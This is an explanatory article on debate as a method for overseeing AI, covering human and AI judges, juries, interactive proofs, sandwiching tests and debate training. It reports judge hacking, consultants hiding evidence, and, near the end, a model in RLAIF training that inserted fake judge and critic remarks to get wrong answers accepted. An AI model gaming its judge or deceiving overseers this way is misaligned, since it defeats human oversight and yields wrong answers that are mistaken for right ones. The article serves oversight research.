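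A final accuracy of 57.6% (53 correct answers out of 92) is modest for a choice between two statements. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The low starting point also makes the gain look larger. People with the false general belief went from 20% correct on the specific questions before the debate to 44% after it, but they would have reached about 50% by answering at random afterwards. People who began with the true belief improved from 62% to 70%, which random answering would not produce, though that change was too small to be conclusive in a group of 47.

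The consultancy group also started about ten points higher than the debate group, so the two groups' final scores are closer than their changes in score suggest. With groups of 80 and 92 people, a gap of nine points could be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that debates corrected more people than they misled, but weaker evidence that someone who has read a debate is a reliable judge.

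#### What voting added

After three of the experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. They counted the members' separate answers as votes, and the groups never met to vote. In the weighted version, each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, so one person with a confidence of 90 outvoted two people at 40.

Between 54% and 63% of the individuals in those three experiments were right after the debate. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will have a correct majority 63% of the time, so the 62.5% in the table is about what we would expect from averaging out random errors. Weighting by confidence increased the number of correct groups only from 45 to 47.

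Voting was much less effective at correcting errors that judges shared. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members of a group had started with the true general belief, but 44% of the time when most had started with the false one, the same as for single judges with that belief. Discussion did not improve accuracy either. People who talked for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

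#### AI models as judges

A hospital might prefer a cheaper AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models, and the table shows how six of them answered without any induced belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
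| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The commercial models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate, but they still ended far ahead of the human judges. Gemma, a small model, fell to the level of guessing, which suggests it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one.

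The researchers also instructed models to hold the true or the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unlike the people. When told to hold the false belief, it was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after, though Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The instructions told each model to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions. The claim in the paper's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate fits most of the models but not all.

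When judges share their errors, requiring them to agree can make them less accurate. In three-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Where most members held the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Outnumbered copies gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Seven judges did no better than three. When the panel mixed models from different developers, discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges from 58% to 64%. Those panels also had varied demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

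### When the judge has already seen the answer

A doctor usually reads the agent's recommendation before deciding whether it is sound, and knows that the agent is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied judges in this position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes.

In one experiment, researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six research questions from the model, meant to help them check its answer.

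People with this help were right 73% of the time, and people without it were right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer from the model would have given 75% accuracy, so on average the participants' checking did not improve on the model's answers.

Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer when that answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Participants' explanations suggest this happened because they searched for something that contradicted the model, didn't find it, and took this as support. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Domain experts judged that only 39% of the model's suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, so a failed search was weak evidence.

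In a preliminary experiment, 192 people talked freely with an older model. They scored 69%, or 73% if they had also read one argument for each side, while the model alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds, and they say their results provide little evidence about stronger protocols.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got it wrong, and the most accurate had exchanged none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 80% of the rest,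 together they score 86%, even though the person has caught no errors on questions she couldn't already answer. The advantage of working together disappears once the model also knows everything she knows.

### Judges with opposing beliefs

Judges sometimes have strong opinions about the subject of a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

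| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The paper emphasises a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges against 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The mainstream judges' figure is larger because they did so badly with a consultant. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics.

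Much of debate's advantage came from keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges who began with a confident wrong answer corrected it in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

AI judges given personas modelled on the participants scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges with an induced belief ended up about as accurate as humans. The gap between AI and human judges may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model already knows.

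### Why the results differ

The experiments compare debate with different alternatives. In both studies that favoured debate, the consultant argued for a false answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Recchia and colleagues used a model that gave its own best answer and was right 75% of the time, a much harder score to beat. They knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten a leading model that chose its own answers. A hospital would need that comparison before concluding that a doctor's review improves on the agent's recommendations.

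In a debate, the opponent also supplies contrary evidence that the judge might miss. Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find such evidence themselves and often failed, even though they had recorded an opinion before seeing the model's answer. Writing down one's own view first therefore doesn't seem to be enough protection.

Debate also helps more when the judge lacks the decisive facts. Elasky and colleagues point out that experiments have often used such judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, the judges could not see the story that the questions were about, and people judged better than models did. The participants in the technology debates also knew little at the start. Debate helps less when an AI judge already knows the facts, or when a lay judge can't follow the law of evidence even after reading about it.

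### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

If researchers know that doctors misread "stopped at own request", they can warn the doctors or display the laboratory results beside the phrase. Errors that nobody has noticed are harder to handle. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposed a rule for such errors. The rule assumes that people judge at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

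Under the rule, the challenger may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the person's answers to them with any answers it likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can then win only with an argument that would still hold despite that many errors.

If ε is 1%, the challenger can replace the doctors' answers on 40 of the 4,000 records. The agent claims that the drug harmed at most 60 patients, and the doctors, misled by the phrase, would find exactly 60. The challenger replaces the 40 wrong answers, the count rises to 100, and the agent loses.

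This protection can also lead people to reject an honest agent's acceptable proposal. Even if the doctors had read every record correctly, the challenger could still have got 40 harmless cases counted as harmful, raising the count from 100 to 140. The agent could then safely defend only the claim that the drug harmed at most 140 patients, or 3.5%. If the hospital accepts a rate of no more than 3%, it would reject the rule even though the true rate, 2.5%, meets its standard.

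The judges' error rate depends heavily on what counts as "all questions". Doctors might misjudge 1% of ordinary records but most of the records that come up in debates, because trained debaters steer towards records that doctors misjudge. The 1% measured on ordinary records could then make the doctors seem more reliable as judges than they are. UK AISI notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but the error rate on those questions remains an assumption.

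A commenter on the proposal objected that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can check a sample, and that developers could otherwise raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method sets ε by what the system can tolerate and doesn't measure how often people are wrong. The same commenter worried that the challenger could use its whole allowance on the few questions that matter. In the dosing case, 40 replacements would cover two-thirds of the excluded patients.

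The challenger's set is also too large to write down. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of the challenger before the debate, asking the copy about each question separately, and using random questions to check that the copy doesn't replace too many answers. The copy would have to predict which answers will matter, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

### Juries

A jury makes it harder to find a claim that the judges get wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

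Suppose each of three judges has a blind spot covering 1% of possible claims. If the blind spots are the same, a majority vote gets 1% of claims wrong, just as one judge would. If they are independent, at least two judges share a blind spot on only about 0.03% of claims, so a debater has far fewer false claims to exploit, though a system that searches widely enough may still find them.

A mixed jury can be less accurate than its best member. Suppose a pharmacist and a research nurse each judge the 40 misleading records correctly 80% of the time, because they look at laboratory results first. If a doctor who is right 10% of the time joins them, the majority is right about 67% of the time, so the pharmacist alone would do better on these records. The hospital gains from the jury only because it doesn't know in advance which records will be in dispute or who will misread them.

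The experiments with voting don't test this defence properly. The researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so the debaters didn't search for a false claim that a jury would accept. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore concern average cases, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst claims a debater could reach to be the crucial test.

### When a person carries out a check wrongly

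How many checks does a judge need if she sometimes makes mistakes? Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a formula. They study one AI system defending a claim before one person, who requests details and checks them. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. To catch a false claim, the check must be able to expose it and the person must do it properly, which happens with a chance of at least *c*(1 − *q*). The chance that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most

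1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

For a fixed number *n* of checks, multiplying gives

(1 − *c*(1 − *q*))^*n*.

The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, so she is certain to accept a true claim only if she does every check correctly. If the AI system always supplies the details she needs, her chance of accepting a true claim is therefore at least *c*^*n*.

In the earlier example of counting published papers, a random check exposed a false claim at least 1 time in 4, so *q* is 0.75. The table shows how many such checks are needed to keep the chance of accepting a false claim at 5% or less.

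| Chance of doing a check correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 100% |
| 99% | 11 | 90% |
| 95% | 12 | 54% |
| 90% | 12 | 28% |
| 80% | 14 | 4% |

Human error hardly changes the number of checks needed, but it can greatly reduce the chance of accepting a true claim, because each extra check could reject it by mistake. Having several people vote on each check reduces this risk. If three doctors are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 99.3% of the time. Eleven checks are then enough, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim rises from 54% to 92%, though this takes 33 judgments instead of 12.

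Random checking is impractical when a single fault could be anywhere. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference timetable with 100 requirements, of which only one may be violated. An organiser who checks requirements at random and is right 90% of the time needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target, and would almost certainly make a mistake along the way.

Several small checks can still be better than one large one. The paper compares multiplying two tables of numbers in full with running five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. It assumes that a person gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time, which leaves about a 6% chance of accepting a wrong product. For the same total effort, the five tests reduce that chance to 3.3%, while the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls only from 93.8% to 91.1%. The comparison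 depends on invented figures for mental effort, and if the full multiplication took half as much effort, it would also meet both of the paper's targets.

The value of *c* has to hold whatever the AI system says, including when it presents accurate details in a confusing way. An average success rate from a test with volunteers doesn't establish this. For the 40 misleading records, *c* would be 10% even if the doctors' average were 99%. A hospital can use the formula to calculate how many checks it needs against random error, but the formula can't protect against systematic errors that nobody has measured.

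Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people. They ran simulations with an AI model in the person's place, though it used neither the prescribed checks nor the formula's threshold. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% to 9% of the answers when a stronger model was told to defend a wrong one. On a harder set of questions, where the stronger model was not told to deceive, Haiku accepted unchanged 32% of its wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's approval was no longer a sign that an answer was correct.

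### Who judges, how many, and how to combine their votes

For the dosing decision, the hospital should choose judges who are likely to make different mistakes. A doctor, a pharmacist and a research nurse are a better panel than three doctors from the same department, even if those three are each slightly more accurate on ordinary records. It need not exclude people with unpopular opinions, since debate helped the COVID-19 sceptics about as much as it helped everyone else. Where possible, the judges should read the debate without knowing which side the agent originally took. No experiment here tested that precaution, but it removes the cue that Recchia and colleagues' participants relied on.

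Three judges are a reasonable start. If each judge is right 59% of the time, using three instead of one raises accuracy to about 63%. Five such judges would reach 67% and eleven would reach 73%, if their errors were independent. Judges who are right 90% of the time gain more from the first few votes and gain little after five. Splitting the claim further, so that each judge is right more often, may therefore be a better use of money than a larger panel.

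The judges should vote separately before they talk. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy in the technology debates, and forced agreement harmed the panels of identical models. Confidence is useful mainly for deciding which cases need more attention. In a pool of human judgments made after debates in Carro and colleagues' study, 61% were correct. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 were correct 75% of the time but made up only 28% of the total, and about 56% of the rest were correct. The hospital could send unsure or divided verdicts to a specialist. Giving confident judges more votes is riskier once debaters train against the panel, since the consultant in the same study raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate.

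Because wrongly accepting the dosing rule could harm patients, the hospital might require all three judges to agree before adopting it. With independent judges who are right 59% of the time, this lowers the chance of accepting a false claim from 37% to 7%, but also lowers the chance of accepting a true one from 63% to 21%.

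## Testing whether the help is real

A hospital can choose its judges well and still not know whether debate helps them. To find out, it has to test debate on questions whose answers it already knows. But debate is meant for questions that people can't answer reliably, where nobody can check the judges' verdicts.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a subject in which an AI system knows more than a layperson, but an expert can still tell right answers from wrong ones. The layperson supervises the system with the help of the protocol, and the researchers use the expert's answers only to mark the results. Michael (2024) explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that if laypeople reach the expert's level, that is evidence that experts using the same protocol could get reliable answers beyond their own level.

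To test debate on decisions like the dosing rule, the hospital could collect several hundred past analyses and ask a statistician to plant a fault, such as a filter that drops harmed patients, in half of them. Doctors who can't read code would then judge the analyses. Some would work alone, some would question a single consultant, and some would read a debate. The statistician should record where each fault is, because a doctor may reject a faulty analysis for an unrelated reason.

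### Experiments with people

Bowman and colleagues put sandwiching into practice in 2022. People talked with a language model while answering factual exam questions, or questions about long stories that they didn't have time to finish reading. Recchia and colleagues suspected that people had simply accepted the model's answers to factual questions they couldn't answer themselves, but found no sign of this in the story questions. That strategy would have been little use there, since people wouldn't already know the plot of a story they hadn't read.

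Parrish and colleagues tested debate on hard reading questions and found that it didn't help people answer them (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). With two turns, a debater can make an argument and reply once, but has no further turn to press an opponent who avoids the point.

In the next experiment, the judge decided when to end the debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and the judge did not. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other defended a tempting wrong one. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to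 250 characters of quotations verified by the software, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of the story per round.

The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They also left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle. Judges saw both debaters' latest speeches at the same time, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed the answer.

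After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right. If *p* was the final probability given to the right answer and *t* the number of times the judge had asked for another round, the judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who gives the right answer 80% loses 0.32 points, one who gives it 50% loses 1 point, and one who gives it 1% loses 6.6 points. Because being confidently wrong loses so many points, judges do best by reporting what they really think. Each extra round loses a judge about as many points as dropping from 83% to 80% on the right answer, which discouraged judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

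Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 33% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. In 46% of them, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of mistakes happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence from the judge.

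Michael and colleagues infer from this that more skilled debaters would make debate better, because honest debaters would miss less, and consultancy worse, because dishonest consultants would hide more. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate and consultancy did equally well, which fits this view if GPT-4 was poor at both arguing and deceiving. The comparison between the human conditions is imperfect because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but designed the consultancies only in June, when participants had had months of practice at judging and misleading.

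### How much of the gap closes

A result of 84% means little without knowing what the judge would have scored alone and what an expert would have scored. Performance gap recovered expresses the improvement as a share of the distance between the two:

(accuracy with the method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

Before the debate began, judges in the New York experiment nearly always put their chances close to 50%, so 50% is a fair baseline for the judge alone. The ceiling is 100%, because the researchers kept only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly. Debate therefore recovered

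(84 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 68%

of the gap. Other baselines give quite different figures for the same experiment.

| Method | Baseline | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (84%) | Judge alone (50%) | 68% |
| Consultancy (74%) | Judge alone (50%) | 48% |
| Debate (84%) | Consultancy (74%) | 38% |

The share of the gap recovered also depends on the ceiling. If the hospital's statisticians were right about only 95% of the analyses, an accuracy of 84% would count as recovering 76% of the gap, even though the doctors' verdicts would be no more accurate.

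The share of the gap recovered can also be negative. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, the people who scored 69% recovered −24% of the gap, measured against the model's own score of 75%.

### Experiments with models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-story design with language models as debaters. They varied how persuasive the models were and measured the judges' accuracy. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The effect also appeared with judges whose preferences the models had not been optimised to satisfy. Human judges' stated confidence was closer to their real accuracy after debates than after consultancies. Debate also remained more accurate than consultancy when the researchers discarded verdicts below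 a confidence threshold, whatever threshold they chose.

Part of the decline in consultancy may have come from the AI judge, which Michael points out sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. Suppose the consultant argues for the wrong answer on 50 of 100 questions and the judge sides with it on 90. Even if all 10 rejections are correct, the judge's accuracy is only 60%. A judge that nearly always sides with the consultant will do badly in consultancy, and debate will look good by comparison.

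In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried to remove this problem by training a judge to be better calibrated. They found that judges were still more accurate when the debaters had trained to win. Training consultants to persuade did not have this effect. However, in the earlier, preliminary results of *NYU debate training update*, judge accuracy also rose with debater skill in baselines without debate's distinctive features. The later analysis deserves more weight, but the change suggests that the comparison depends on exactly how researchers build the baseline.

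Kenton and colleagues moved beyond stories in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models to judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy when they assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time, but its lead was smaller than in the story experiments. They also found some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable.

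On closed-book exam questions, where no text was hidden from the judge, Michael reports no positive results from debate. Debate can beat consultancy and still not be worth using. A judge who would score 70% alone might score 60% after hearing a consultant and 70% after a debate. Debate would then have avoided the harm the consultant did without improving on the judge's own score.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) reports that in debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, smarter judges did better, while the debaters' success stayed about the same as they became smarter. Greater ability helps both debaters equally, so its effect largely cancels out. This encouraging result assumes that the two debaters really do argue against each other.

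In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did not meaningfully improve on consultancy in a test without hidden text. They paired GPT-5-mini with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B, on programming problems and logic puzzles. Letting a debater write four speeches and submit the best one did not change the overall result. In a later study with Goyal, they found clear gains only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

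### Passing on evidence and explaining a fault

Hiding a story from a human judge creates an information gap but hardly any capability gap, because the judge reads English as well as the debaters do. A good debater only has to find the right passages and stop the opponent from misrepresenting them.

Success at this shows little about whether debate would help a doctor who has the agent's code but needs someone to explain it, because a debater who can quote accurately may still explain badly.

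The hospital can test these two kinds of help separately. Some doctors would see only the agent's tables, and others would also see the code. Within each group, some would read a debate and some would work alone. If debate helps the doctors who can't see the code but not those who can, the debaters are mainly passing on evidence.

A further group could see the lines of code that the debaters quoted, without their arguments. Suppose doctors are right 52% of the time with the code alone, 70% with the quoted lines and 74% with the full debate. Most of the improvement would then come from knowing where to look, and a critic that highlights suspicious lines would be nearly as good as a debate and much quicker to read. If the quoted lines brought them only to 54%, most of the improvement would come from the arguments.

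### What the consultant has to defend

Michael and colleagues made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time because they wanted a worst case of RLHF. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing the consultant to defend an assigned answer can make consultancy artificially weak. A real system usually offers the answer it thinks is right.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Judges reach the right verdict 90% of the time when a consultant defends a right answer and 58% when it defends a wrong one. With equal numbers of each, they are right 74% of the time, as in the New York experiment. In debates, they are right 84% of the time, whether the system's original answer was right or wrong. The table shows the results over 1,000 answers if the system chooses its own answers and 900 of them are right.

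| Procedure | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Consultancy | 90 | 42 | 86.8% |
| Debate | 144 | 16 | 84.0% |

Debate has the lowest accuracy here and accepts the fewest wrong answers. In the forced version the order reverses, with debate scoring 84%, consultancy 74% and accepting everything 50%. Neither ranking is enough to decide which procedure the hospital should use. Compared with consultancy, debate prevents 26 wrong acceptances but adds 54 wrong rejections, so it is the better choice if accepting a harmful rule is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a good one. Real judges who knew the system was usually right would probably accept more of its answers, which would change all of these numbers.

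In open consultancy, the system chooses the answer it defends. Kenton and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues both found this baseline difficult to beat reliably. Recchia and colleagues add that the original definition of open consultancy is more demanding than the version either group used. The system's own answers should also be a baseline, since adding a person can make the results worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

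Open consultancy also has a weakness as a test, because a system that is right 90% of the time gives judges few wrong answers to catch, and today's systems may not try hard to defend the wrong answers they give. In the discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a commenter suggested training the consultant to be convincing, with a very small extra reward for bad answers. If the consultant still ended up honest, the reason would be that honesty convinces the judge, rather than luck.

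A version that takes less work skips the training. The consultant writes eight arguments for each of two answers and submits whichever of the 16 the judge finds most convincing. The commenter thought this somewhat unrealistic, because it gives the consultant a perfect model of the judge, which no current system has. It would still be a stricter test for the hospital than using a consultant that writes only one argument.

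### Choosing a score and a sample

How researchers score judges can also change which protocol does best. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used macro-F1, an average that penalises judges who accept or reject everything, but a commenter on their results raised a problem with it. Suppose half the answers are wrong and two judges guess at random. One accepts half the answers and scores 0.50. The other accepts 90% of them and scores about 0.40. Both are right half the time, so a protocol that only made judges more willing to reject answers could raise the score by almost 10 points without making them more accurate. Researchers can avoid this by counting the wrong answers accepted and the right answers rejected separately.

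Accuracy also doesn't measure how much better a debater does by telling the truth, which matters for training. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how far a protocol favours truth-telling over deception. The debaters' scores in the New York experiment can illustrate the difference between this measure and accuracy. Each debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to its side.

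A judge who picks the right side every time but is never more than 55% sure gives the truthful debater an advantage of only 0.29 points. A judge who is right 84% of the time and always 90% sure gives the truthful debater an average advantage of 2.16 points. The less accurate judge would therefore give debaters a much stronger incentive to be truthful, but would also give large rewards to some lies.

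Small tests can easily miss a real improvement. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 74% to 84% requires about 260 independent judgments for each procedure. Judgments from the same doctor aren't fully independent, so the hospital would need more. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 people to answer 48 questions each, which they estimated would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points.

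The hospital should record each doctor's opinion before the debate. Carro and colleagues note that this separates the effect of debate from what the judge already knew. AI judges tend to favour longer arguments and may favour whichever answer comes first, so testers using them should also limit the length of speeches and repeat every debate with the order of the answers reversed.

### What a pass allows

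A good result supports using debate with similar judges, on similar questions, with debaters of similar skill. The hospital could then let doctors use debates to review routine dosing analyses while a statistician continues to check a sample. A bad result also applies only to the debaters tested. In 2023, debate with GPT-4 did no better than consultancy, but this did not show that stronger debaters would fail.

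It is harder to know what happens when debaters train to win. Kenton and colleagues say their experiments provide no direct evidence about debate as a training method, and consider them a sensible check before training begins. Prompted models may not exploit a judge's weaknesses because they haven't been rewarded for finding them. An agent trained against the hospital's doctors might steer debates towards the records they misread, so the doctors' score from before training would no longer apply. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that how quickly a judge gets worse during training may matter more than how good it was at the start.

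The human debates give mixed evidence about what skilled opponents do. The New York debaters competed for places on a leaderboard, and their judges usually found the truth. The physics debaters who worked with Barnes and Christiano also tried to win, and they discovered obfuscated arguments. The subject is one likely reason for the difference, because an honest debater can usually answer a false claim about a short story by quoting the story, but may have no quick way to find the error in a long physics argument. The hospital should therefore include some analyses whose faults are spread over many steps, even if a single bad filter is much easier to plant.

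Most of these experiments also let debaters argue however they liked within a word limit, so we can learn little from them about protocols that make debaters split claims or put odds on each part. Sudhir and colleagues argue more generally that existing debate experiments don't carry over to other protocols. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of free-form debate itself.

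Sandwiching can only test questions that some expert can answer. Applying its results to questions that no expert can answer assumes that the protocol will close the gap between experts and the AI as well as it closed the gap between laypeople and experts. An expert judge knows more than a layperson, which should help, but the AI may be more capable than she is, and the hidden-story tests didn't include that kind of gap.

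Passing a test on factual questions also doesn't show that the system is doing what people want. Michael gives this as a reason to doubt that a method for getting true answers would solve alignment. People's instructions may not match what they want, and they might want something different after more thought. A debate could establish that the agent counted every harmed patient correctly, but the hospital might have asked for a rule that reduces serious harm, while its patients cared more about staying out of hospital.

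## Training AI systems with debate

In most experiments so far, researchers instructed models to argue but did not train them to win. When a developer trains models with debate, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and each debate changes how the models argue in the next one.

Suppose a judge reads the same solution eight times and accepts it five times, but accepts it six times out of eight when the solution also includes the sentence "This follows from a standard result." Training then makes that sentence more likely in future solutions, whether or not the standard result exists. The critic learns in the same way, and gets as much reward for an invented error that the judge believes as for a real one.

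Supporters of debate expect competition to limit this, because a critic can win by exposing an empty phrase, which removes the reward for using it. For years there was little evidence for or against this. In 2023, Radhakrishnan reported that one attempt to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, and Arnesen and colleagues reported the first improvement in 2024. Both used reading comprehension questions and measured how often the judge was right, whereas a developer cares more about whether the trained model's own answers improve.

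### One training step

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, measures this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training and could solve about 66% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, much as a new system might overtake the older one that supervises its training.

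One model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. A training step went as follows:

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons privately, and writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is right. It does so eight times independently.
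4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six votes favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. A critique that exceeds the word limit loses some of its reward.
5. The training algorithm makes the responses that earned more reward more likely, and the others less likely.

The algorithm compares responses by generating several versions of one turn while keeping everything before it fixed. Sometimes it writes several critiques of one solution and collects the judge's votes on each. At other times it writes several solutions to one problem and has the critic answer each. Training is divided about equally between the solution writer and the critic.

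The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to set these rewards. For comparison, they also trained the model once with the judge but no critic, and once with a program that rewarded correct final answers. The second method shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first response. The team's blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may lie, as long as the proposer's answers improve. A hospital could therefore use such a critic to train a better dosing agent and still have no reason to show the critic's objections to a doctor, who needs objections that are true.

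### Reward without accuracy

When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The judge was becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. To track this, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

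TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.63. Later it accepts 69 of the right ones and 28 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen to 0.97 and the MCC has fallen to 0.14, although the solutions are no more accurate.

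The proposer's main trick was to imitate other participants. About 30% of the way through training, around 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60% almost all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary finishes letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may receive it later in the afternoon. The proposer also wrote that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow. That run had no critic, and the judge accepted the answer.

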